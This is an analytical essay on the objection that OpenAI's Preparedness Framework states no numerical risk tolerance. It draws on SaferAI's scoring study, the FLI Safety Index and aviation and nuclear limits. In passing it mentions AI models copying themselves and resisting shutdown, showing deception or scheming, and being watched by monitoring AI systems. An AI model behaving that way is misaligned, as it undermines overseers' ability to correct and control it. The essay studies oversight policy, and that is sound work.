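# The objection that OpenAI's capability thresholds lack a stated risk tolerance

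## OpenAI's capability thresholds and the idea of a risk tolerance

OpenAI's written policy requires it to add safeguards once one of its AI models reaches a described level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Researchers in risk management, above all SaferAI, a group that scores AI companies' safety policies, object that OpenAI has never stated its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept. Without one, they argue, nobody outside the company can check whether the thresholds are set correctly or the safeguards are strong enough.

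OpenAI issued its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version on 15 April 2025. By August 2026 the company was rewriting it again because a model named Astra had come close to the upper threshold in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that threshold, the first of its models to do so, and linked to the April 2025 version as the policy it was applying. This section describes that version.

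### How the Preparedness Framework works

Much of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) depends on its definition of "severe harm": the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company set this threshold high to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, and it addresses lesser harms through other safety work.

OpenAI first decides which abilities to watch. An ability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates passes five tests:

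- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm at the end of the path meets the definition above.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it.

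The first test requires only that a path exists, however unlikely anyone is to follow it to the end. Three categories pass: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI uses "AI self-improvement" to mean a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI calls five other areas "Research Categories", including nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It studies these areas but has set no High or Critical level for them.

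For each tracked category, staff then write a threat model, an account of who or what could cause severe harm and how. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews and approves it. OpenAI derives two capability thresholds from the threat model, each describing something a model might do alone or help a person do. A model at *High* significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A model at *Critical* presents a meaningful risk of opening a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI's shorter announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes *High* capabilities as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and *Critical* capabilities as introducing unprecedented ones.

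| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, once connected to equipment, carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without a human |
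| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | With tools, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them without a human; or plans and executes new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone |
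| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research: either it is a superhuman research scientist, or for several months it produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time that 2024 progress took |

OpenAI compares the "highly dangerous new threat" in biology to a novel agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A, which combines high mortality with ease of transmission. The company writes that such an agent could cause millions of deaths.

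At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model, and must protect the model against theft while developing it. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In April 2025 it had not yet worked out the Critical safeguards, so the entry for each category requires it to halt further development until it has. The duties at High also vary by category. Self-improvement requires only the security controls, while cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally.

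OpenAI first uses automated tests to check whether a model has reached a threshold. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed it. These tests measure proxies, which in biology include the acquisition of sensitive knowledge at five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. Slower "deep dives" can follow, such as laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations, and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. Testers use the model's strongest settings, a variant that hardly ever refuses, and the best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would try to get the most out of the model. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

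The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group can also ask for a deep dive. OpenAI calls the determination a "holistic judgment", based not on any single score but on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff list the plausible ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, assign a safeguard to each, and choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. They treat malicious users and misaligned models separately. OpenAI can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting access to trusted customers. For a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues ends its developers did not intend, the options include cutting off its internet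 access and having a second AI system monitor it. Staff record all this in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also considers the danger that other developers' models already pose. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. An early outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found this version better organised than the first but criticised the passages on safeguards for generally not specifying a level of assurance.

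The advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. The company lists "accepting any residual risks" among leadership's tasks. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. So whenever a model above a threshold is released, a particular person at OpenAI has accepted some remaining risk. The objection is about what limit, if any, that person applies to that risk.

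### Risk, risk tolerance and capability threshold

"Risk" has a narrower meaning in risk management than in ordinary speech. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and the level of risk as a measure of that combination. One simple way to calculate the level is to multiply likelihood by severity. A 1 in 100 chance of a thousand deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, although many people would regard the second as worse, and a regulator may treat it more strictly.

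A risk tolerance is a limit on the level of estimated risk that an organisation will accept. Koessler and colleagues prefer the term "risk threshold" and list "risk limit" and "tolerability limit" as other names for the same thing. Their template for AI is a statement that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause *X* amount of economic damage must not rise by more than *Y* percentage points. In symbols, a tolerance of the simplest kind has the form

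P(harm ≥ *s*, per unit of time or activity) ≤ *p*

where *s* is the severity and *p* the highest acceptable probability. An organisation can state several such pairs, with a smaller *p* for each larger *s*. It can also use ranges or even words ("proceed only if the risk is low"), though Koessler and colleagues note that regulators very rarely settle for words.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but does not fix *s* or *p*. To estimate the risk from a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, an analyst has to know how many people would try, how many of them the safeguards would stop, how often the rest would succeed and how many people each success would kill. Two companies with identically worded High thresholds could run very different risks if one sold its model to a few vetted laboratories and the other offered it to hundreds of millions of people. Capability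 thresholds are attractive because testers can measure abilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now while using a stated risk tolerance to help set them.

The first version of OpenAI's framework blurred the distinction between capability and risk. OpenAI (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical "risk", but defined the grades by what the models could do. For example, a model was a medium risk in cybersecurity if it made attackers markedly more productive at key tasks, and the suggested threshold was halving the time needed. OpenAI allowed itself to deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation. To get that score, staff repeated the same tests with the model's safeguards switched on. In version 2, OpenAI called this practice flawed and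 dropped it, along with the low and medium grades. It now assesses what the model can do and, separately, how well the safeguards work.

A definition of severity is not a risk tolerance either. "Thousands of deaths" specifies the severity, *s*, but not the acceptable probability, *p*, so a company that accepts a 1 in 10 chance of such an event could use the same definition as one that accepts 1 in 10 million. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, sets a far lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework. Its harms in scope include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but this definition also lacks a probability.

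Some rules for accepting risk set no limit. The best known is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains the test in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). A plant's operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble that a further safety measure would require, and must take the measure unless these are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For high risks, ONR's starting point for gross disproportion is a factor of ten, a figure from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. This rule is demanding, but it only compares one option with the next, so an operator could take every reasonable measure and still be left with a risk that nobody ought to run. A ceiling alone would give an operator just beneath it no reason to reduce the risk further, and British nuclear regulation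 uses both a ceiling and ALARP.

### Two stated tolerances

In American aviation the limit applies to what can go wrong with an aircraft's systems. The law requires that any "catastrophic failure condition" be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives these phrases a numerical meaning in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Catastrophic means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Extremely improbable means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. Koessler and colleagues took the same figure from the FAA's guidance of 1988, which the 2024 circular replaced without changing the number. Less serious failures have looser limits:

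| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|
| Major (for example, physical distress to passengers, possibly injuries) | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous (for example, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew) | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | about 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA describes an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to see in the working life of all aircraft of a type. If those aircraft together fly 100 million hours, a failure exactly at the numerical limit has roughly a one in ten chance of ever happening. But the limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure about once in ten million hours.

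The number also has less authority than people who cite it sometimes suggest. The circular is guidance and is not legally binding, and the FAA treats a calculation that meets the number as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. It generally also wants engineering judgement and qualitative analysis, because the calculations are uncertain.

The British nuclear figures concern the risk to a person rather than the failure of a machine. For someone outside a nuclear site, ONR treats a risk of death from accidents at the site as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues give the same two numbers, but per "plant-year". ONR calls the risks between these limits tolerable, which it distinguishes from acceptable. Society lives with a tolerable risk for the sake of the benefits, and expects the operator to keep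 reducing it. Most nuclear activities fall in this band, but the ALARP duty applies above and below it too.

ONR sets a separate limit and objective for accidents that kill 100 people or more, whether immediately or eventually. The total risk of such an accident at a site should stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and the objective is 1 in 10 million. The limit is ten times stricter than the one for an individual death. Here too, most of the numbers are policy, and only those derived from the regulations on ionising radiation are legally binding. ONR is likely to consider shutting down a site that exceeds a limit, but it may let the site continue if there is no reasonably practicable way to lower the risk in the short term.

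ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security. A saboteur or thief is an "intelligent adversary" who plans, and in ONR's view that kind of threat does not lend itself to numerical estimates as many accidents do, so its inspectors assess it qualitatively. Two of OpenAI's three tracked categories, biology and cybersecurity, largely concern deliberate attackers. The nuclear figures are therefore better evidence of what a published limit looks like than of anyone's ability to calculate compliance with one for terrorism. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, describes structured safety arguments, of the kind other industries use, as a goal, and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

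The aviation and nuclear limits each state a harm and its probability per flight-hour or per year. Without such a unit, the probability would mean nothing. An AI developer would have to choose its own unit and decide whether to limit the total risk or only the risk that its models add. The following example, including its figures, is invented to show only the form that a tolerance for AI-assisted biological attack could take: "With its safeguards in place, no model we release may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more."

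## The argument that OpenAI states no risk tolerance

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, first asked OpenAI for something close to a risk tolerance in largely friendly comments on the 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework. It praised OpenAI for planning safety tests at every doubling of effective computing power, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase, and for letting the board overturn the chief executive's decisions. But the first of its ten suggestions was to attach an estimate of likelihood and damage to each capability level.

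SaferAI gave the example of an employee leaking a model, which a terrorist then uses to create a new biological threat that kills 1% of the population. It wanted OpenAI to estimate the probability of each such scenario, even with a range as wide as 0.1% to 1%, to show roughly the total risk. SaferAI thought OpenAI might already have made these estimates privately and, if so, wanted it to publish them.

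SaferAI's researchers have since developed the suggestion into an argument. The fullest version is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study from December 2025 that they revised in 2026. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company that releases a product able to cause severe harm accepts some level of risk.
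2. If the company does not state that level, its choice of safeguards sets the level silently.
3. Outsiders then can neither judge the level nor see it loosen.
4. OpenAI states no level.

So nobody outside OpenAI can judge how much risk the company accepts, or notice if it starts to accept more.

### How a company sets a limit without stating it

Few people dispute that releasing a powerful model means accepting some risk. OpenAI's leadership is formally responsible for accepting whatever risk remains after safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", and "enough" implies a standard. The argument would still hold if leaders judged each release on its merits, without a fixed standard, because it requires only that they accept some level of risk with each release, and that level could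 vary.

A example with invented numbers illustrates the idea that safeguards set an implicit risk tolerance. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for serious help with a biological weapon. The safeguards stop 99% of them, and each of the ten who get through has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack. The probability of an attack is then about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the company's leaders judge these safeguards sufficient, they have accepted that risk, even if nobody calculated it. If they had required safeguards that stop 99.9% of the attempts, they would have accepted a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year.

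An implicit tolerance is much vaguer than a stated one, though. A release shows only that the leaders' limit was no lower than the risk they believed they were running, and they might have been willing to run ten times as much. They might also have misjudged the risk. If the safeguards in the example stop only 90% of attempts in practice, the true probability is about 1 in 100, and the leaders have accepted a risk they might have rejected if they had known about it. A stated limit would not correct a bad estimate, but it would let readers distinguish the risk the company was prepared to take from the risk it thought it was taking, which they cannot do from the release decision alone.

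The implicit level can also change with what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, and Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie a company's standards to industry practice instead of to an absolute level of risk. If one company lowers its standards, the baseline falls for every company that measures itself against it. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A stated tolerance would not remove that pressure, but a company that gave in to it would have to exceed or change a published limit.

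### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has committed to publishing, with each major deployment, the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for this, a joint top mark. An outsider can use that material to attempt an estimate of the risk. But if the estimate comes to 1 in 1,000 a year, the outsider can say only that this is too high, not that it exceeds OpenAI's own limit, because OpenAI hasn't stated one.

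That difference has some legal importance. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what will count as a violation. Still, a regulator could more easily show that a company had exceeded a numerical limit than that it had failed to reduce a risk "sufficiently".

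Outsiders can see some standards loosen by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework, so the claim that they cannot is too strong. Stelling and colleagues' own evidence shows that several companies weakened their documents. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous level of acceleration, and later replaced this with a "substantial" acceleration over "historical rates". xAI put specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. OpenAI committed in its 2023 framework to a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in version 2. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a company can simplify its public document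 while tightening its internal practice.

Loosened standards are much harder to detect when the wording stays the same. OpenAI could approve safeguards that stop 99% of misuse attempts one year and safeguards that stop 95% the next without editing its framework. A published tolerance would help only up to a point, because staff who wanted to release a model could understate its risk to keep it under the limit. The premise therefore holds only in part, since outsiders can see OpenAI change its rules but cannot see it apply the same rules more leniently.

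### Whether OpenAI states a limit

Three OpenAI documents might state a risk tolerance. The first, the Preparedness Framework, defines severe harm in figures but gives no probability for it.

The second document complicates SaferAI's argument. On 15 April 2025, the day it issued version 2, OpenAI also filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) under a voluntary scheme set up by the G7 governments. In it, OpenAI wrote that it evaluates risks by likelihood and potential impact and compares them with "defined risk thresholds". Risks within tolerance are acceptable, others require mitigation, and those above tolerance require redesign, escalation or avoidance. This resembles the three bands of British nuclear regulation, and on its face it means OpenAI has risk tolerances.

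However, OpenAI gave no figure for any of them. The passage describes a company-wide scheme that also covers compliance and reputational damage, and businesses ordinarily set limits on such risks. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI has ever set a limit for a biological attack. The evidence therefore supports the fourth premise only as a claim that OpenAI publishes no tolerance for severe harm, not that it has none.

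The same report contains OpenAI's closest thing to an answer. The company wrote that some risks "resist easy quantification", so it relies on expert judgement, and that a risk acceptable in one product setting may be high in another. Its examples of risks that are hard to quantify were reputational and ethical harm, which are very different from mass casualties. The remark about product settings is true, but it is not a reason to avoid stating a tolerance. A limit on the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack can be the same for every product, even if different products need different safeguards to stay within it.

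The third candidate, the Frontier Governance Framework, also lacks a probability. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, so SaferAI's criticism of the Preparedness Framework is still relevant.

### SaferAI's marks for OpenAI

SaferAI has also rated companies' risk management. In its first ratings, it found risk management inadequate at OpenAI, Meta and xAI, among others (Chow, 2024, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*). Its July 2025 ratings used 65 criteria, scored from 0% if a company's framework does not mention a practice to 100% for exemplary treatment (Semafor, 2025, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*). OpenAI got 33%, just behind Anthropic's 35%, and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak".

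The December 2025 study also uses 65 criteria and covers twelve companies, all of which had published a safety framework after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Another six had made the promise and not kept it. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. They sorted the criteria into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance, and weighted these four dimensions equally. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

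SaferAI read everything a company published for its 2024 ratings, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. For the study, Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and partly because a research paper may describe something the company did only once. OpenAI's 2024 result is therefore not comparable with its later ones.

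OpenAI's marks in the four dimensions were 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%, which average to an overall 33%. Only Anthropic did better. The 28% is for risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes the risk tolerance, and it is the highest of the twelve. (One sentence in the study puts Meta first with 30%, but the tables give Meta 27%.)

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance |
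|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | under 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | under 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | under 10% |

OpenAI came first in this dimension mainly because it describes its triggers and safeguards well. It got 75% for specifying that its safeguards against misuse should resist attempts to get around them, monitor use, and restrict some access to trusted customers. It got 50% each for its tiered capability thresholds and its commitment to halt development at Critical.

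OpenAI's marks were lower on criteria about amounts of risk. It got 25% for showing that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk below a tolerance. No company got more than 10% for setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. OpenAI can therefore have the best mark in the dimension and still be open to the objection, because it earned most of that mark for explaining how it responds to a dangerous capability.

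The 16% for setting a tolerance combines separate scores. Stelling and colleagues first asked whether a company sets out the most risk it will accept in each area. They accepted qualitative answers, such as a described scenario, and gave OpenAI 50%. They then asked whether the company expresses its tolerance as a product of severity and probability, and gave OpenAI 10%. Finally, they assessed the process behind the tolerance by asking whether the company had sought outside guidance or public input and whether it had justified any departure from industry norms. They gave almost every company zero for this and named only Google DeepMind as an exception, so OpenAI also got zero.

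The weights can be roughly recovered from the marks of the three companies that scored above 10%. A weight of about 0.27 on each of the first two criteria gives

0.27 × 50% + 0.27 × 10% ≈ 16%

for OpenAI. It also comes within about a point of the published marks for Meta (75% and 10% on the two criteria) and xAI (50% and, apparently, zero). Other weights fit too, but all of them leave a large share of the mark for things on which OpenAI scored nothing. With these weights, a fully quantified tolerance would raise OpenAI from 16% to about 40%, and the rest would have to come from a better qualitative statement and an account of how the company had arrived at its limit.

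OpenAI received the 10% because its definition of severe harm contains figures. It did not score higher because, according to Stelling and colleagues, it is unclear what probability of severe harm the company would accept.

The 50% shows that SaferAI uses "tolerance" in two senses. If describing the harm to avoid is enough, OpenAI has half stated a tolerance, and most of the other companies have partly stated one. If a tolerance also needs a probability, as Stelling and colleagues say when they explain what a framework should contain, none of the twelve companies states one. The argument needs the stricter sense, because a company that only names the outcomes it wants to prevent has not said how much risk it accepts.

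Meta got its higher mark for more detailed descriptions. It lists catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk, including widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through large-scale fraud. xAI defines harm from misuse as more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than OpenAI's, but sets no tolerance for losing control of a model. Neither company attaches a numerical probability. xAI also received 5% for risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve, so putting a figure on harm doesn't show that a company has the safeguards to prevent it.

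These comparisons also show how much judgement went into the scores. Meta scored 10% on the quantitative criterion for saying it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI scored the same for publishing actual figures, while xAI seems to have received nothing for figures of the same form. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between marks are not always sharp and that reasonable people would sometimes score differently. To address this, they had two more researchers review every score and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780. The gaps between 13%, 16% and 22% are too small to mean much, but anyone can read a company's framework to check whether it gives a probability.

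### Objections to the study

A company might manage risk better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying report that its framework had led readers to expect. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. They add that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but that this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. Their reply seems right for the argument about risk tolerance, which concerns what outsiders can know. If OpenAI faithfully applied a secret limit, its models would be safer, but outsiders still couldn't check it. The possible gap between documents and practice is a stronger objection to treating the ranking as a ranking of safety.

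Stelling and colleagues also concede that they scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. A company could score well for clear capability thresholds even if it had set them far too high. By the same logic, it could earn full marks for publishing a risk tolerance of one catastrophe a decade.

The low marks across the board may suggest that SaferAI is asking for the impossible. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and point out that AI companies are new to practices that other industries developed over decades. Their main reply is that an imaginary company matching the best mark achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall (51% in the abstract), about three times the median. They argue that much of the gap may come from choice, since some company already does each of these things.

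That reply works for much of the study but not for the risk tolerance. No company scored more than 10% for expressing a tolerance as severity and probability, so the industry has no better practice to copy. Stelling and colleagues partly concede this. They suggest that governance may be weak because AI companies haven't adopted existing practices, such as the risk committees and auditors that banks and airlines have long had, while risk analysis may be weak because AI may need methods that do not yet exist.

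SaferAI also has an interest in the result. Its founder, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study, and he and colleagues proposed the risk management framework from which Stelling and colleagues derived all 65 criteria. A company that organised its safety work on a different but sound principle could lose marks for not following SaferAI's framework. Stelling and colleagues answer that the framework draws on established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, that many of the criteria include practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey, and that they resemble provisions in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

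There is a more direct conflict of interest over G42, an Emirati company that came third overall with 24%. The study discloses in a footnote that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 did especially well on governance but scored less than 10% for setting a risk tolerance, so SaferAI's help did not lead to a good mark on that criterion.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies on a wider range of safety practices. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI received a C+ for its safety framework. It received another C+ in the summer edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), where Anthropic got a B-, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. OpenAI's overall score barely moved either, from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale that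 runs to 4.3. (The summer scorecard converts the 2.28 to a C, and the accompanying text to a C+.)

The index is only partly independent of SaferAI. FLI took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, but its own panel of seven academics and policy specialists, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies. The panellists could weigh the indicators as they liked. Their grades therefore give a second opinion on how well the companies do on SaferAI's indicators, but don't test whether those indicators are the right ones.

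Several panellists made much the same complaint. According to FLI's summary, thresholds are rarely quantitative, which leaves the public little chance to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. FLI recommended that OpenAI make its thresholds "measurable, risk-tiered, and externally enforceable" and remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could make its thresholds measurable by publishing the test scores that define High, but still not reveal its risk tolerance.

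FLI listed each company's statements on risk tolerance alongside the EU code of practice, which asks developers for clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, with safety margins. For OpenAI, FLI recorded the definition of severe harm and the two capability thresholds, which it described as corresponding to a qualitative "risk of severe harm". None of the entries for the other four companies with frameworks includes a numerical probability. xAI's wording is the closest to one, with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than one hundred deaths, but "non-trivial" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In a separate document on legal compliance, Anthropic says that whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the scale and probability of harm, but FLI recorded no limit for that probability.

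FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days after OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. FLI listed both of Anthropic's policies as evidence but only the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI, so the panel may have graded OpenAI without its newest document. The marks from SaferAI and FLI apply to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was rewriting by August, as Constantin reported.

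## How much risk "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" allow

OpenAI publishes no figure for the risk it will accept and describes the limit only in words. In the Preparedness Framework, the main phrase is "sufficiently minimize", which describes what safeguards must do to the risk of severe harm before OpenAI will deploy a model at the High threshold. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the word is "acceptable". Vague terms can still set a usable limit. For example, courts have long applied the standard of "reasonable care", and lawyers can often predict what it will require. OpenAI's terms could gain a clear meaning in the same way if its staff had to compare their measurements with a fixed standard, or if outsiders could study a series of past decisions.

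### What the Safety Advisory Group has to decide

For each safeguard on a model above a capability threshold, OpenAI staff set an "efficacy threshold", the level of performance the safeguard must reach. Staff could naturally express this level as a number. For example, if they required a filter to block 99.5% of requests for help making a pathogen, they could combine that figure with an estimate of the number of requests to roughly estimate the remaining risk.

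The framework contains no efficacy thresholds, only examples of things OpenAI could measure. They include how much effort testers need to break a safeguard, how long staff take to close a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), and how many accounts testers can open without being noticed. OpenAI calls the examples illustrative and gives no pass mark for any of them. Where a pass mark might go, there is usually another adjective:

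| OpenAI's words | What they govern | The missing figure |
|---|---|---|
| "unacceptable scale of harm" | How much harm a malicious user can do before monitors step in | Deaths or damage |
| "acceptable time frame" | How quickly monitors and staff must act | Hours or days |
| "sufficiently minimal indications" | How much deception or scheming a model may show | A rate in testing |
| "high recall rate" | How much of a test agent's harmful behaviour monitors must catch | A percentage |
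| "sufficiently addressed" | Whether safeguards cover a known route to severe harm | The risk left on that route |

The right figures depend partly on the deployment, since a model for a few vetted laboratories can have a weaker filter than one for the general public. That is a good reason to leave the figures out of a general policy, but it does not explain why OpenAI doesn't promise to publish them for each model.

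Even the choice of what to measure can imply a risk tolerance. One of OpenAI's examples is the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this count gives little evidence about a sophisticated team that repeatedly jailbreaks a new model. The count would be a sensible measure if the danger arose only when a hundred teams misused the model. A company that relied on it when one team could cause the harm would in effect be accepting the risk of one such team.

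In the Safeguards Report, staff must note any important limitations of their evidence, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether their assessment of the residual risk should be a probability, a range or a paragraph of prose.

The Safety Advisory Group bases its finding on four kinds of evidence:

- the model's level of capability, from the Capabilities Report
- the risks of severe harm described in the threat model, with advice from experts where needed
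- the safeguards and their effectiveness, from the Safeguards Report
- the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, judged partly from public evidence of how those companies protect them

All four help the group estimate how much risk a release would involve or add, but none is a limit to compare that estimate against.

The group can then recommend deployment if it is "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, ask for more evidence that they work, or find them insufficient and propose stricter conditions or better safeguards. The word "confident" also leaves open how sure the group must be. A group that releases models when it is 60% sure they are safe enough will run more risk than one that waits until it is 99% sure.

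OpenAI also wants the group's demands for further action to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe risks, so the group has to weigh disruption against risk. Britain's ALARP rule uses gross disproportion as the test for that trade-off, but OpenAI does not say how the group should make it.

OpenAI keeps an internal record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Over several years, employees could therefore learn roughly how much risk the group accepts. Outsiders would find this harder, because OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes about a deployment, and its list of what it will publish does not mention the assessment of residual risk.

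### How two reviewers could disagree

Suppose a model has reached High in biology, and its Safeguards Report contains the following invented figures. About 200 people a year will make a serious attempt to use the model for a weapon. Refusals and monitoring will stop 98% of them, which leaves four. Each of the four has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing thousands of deaths. The yearly probability of such an attack is then

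4 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 1,250

Without safeguards, the risk would be 200 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 25. OpenAI could halve the risk that remains with safeguards, from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 2,500, by restricting the model to customers whose identity it has verified, but most of the model's users would lose access.

One reviewer, who reads "minimize" as a demand to reduce the risk, finds the safeguards sufficient because they have cut it fiftyfold. The only further step, identity checks, would deprive the public of most of the benefit for a small gain in safety. Her colleague finds the safeguards insufficient because the remaining risk is too high. At 1 in 1,250 a year, it is 80 times the British limit for a nuclear site accident that kills 100 people or more, and this attack would kill thousands. Even with identity checks, the risk would be 40 times that limit.

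Both reviewers accept every figure in the report and have followed OpenAI's procedure. More testing would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how much risk is too much. A stated limit would settle it, in favor of the first reviewer if the limit were 1 in 1,000 a year and the second if it were 1 in 10,000.

Real reviewers would have much worse evidence, and might spend most of their time arguing about the 1 in 5,000 estimate. If it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would settle very little. But a limit can make some arguments unnecessary. Reviewers whose estimates ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5 million could all agree to a release under a limit of 1 in 10,000, without finding out who was right.

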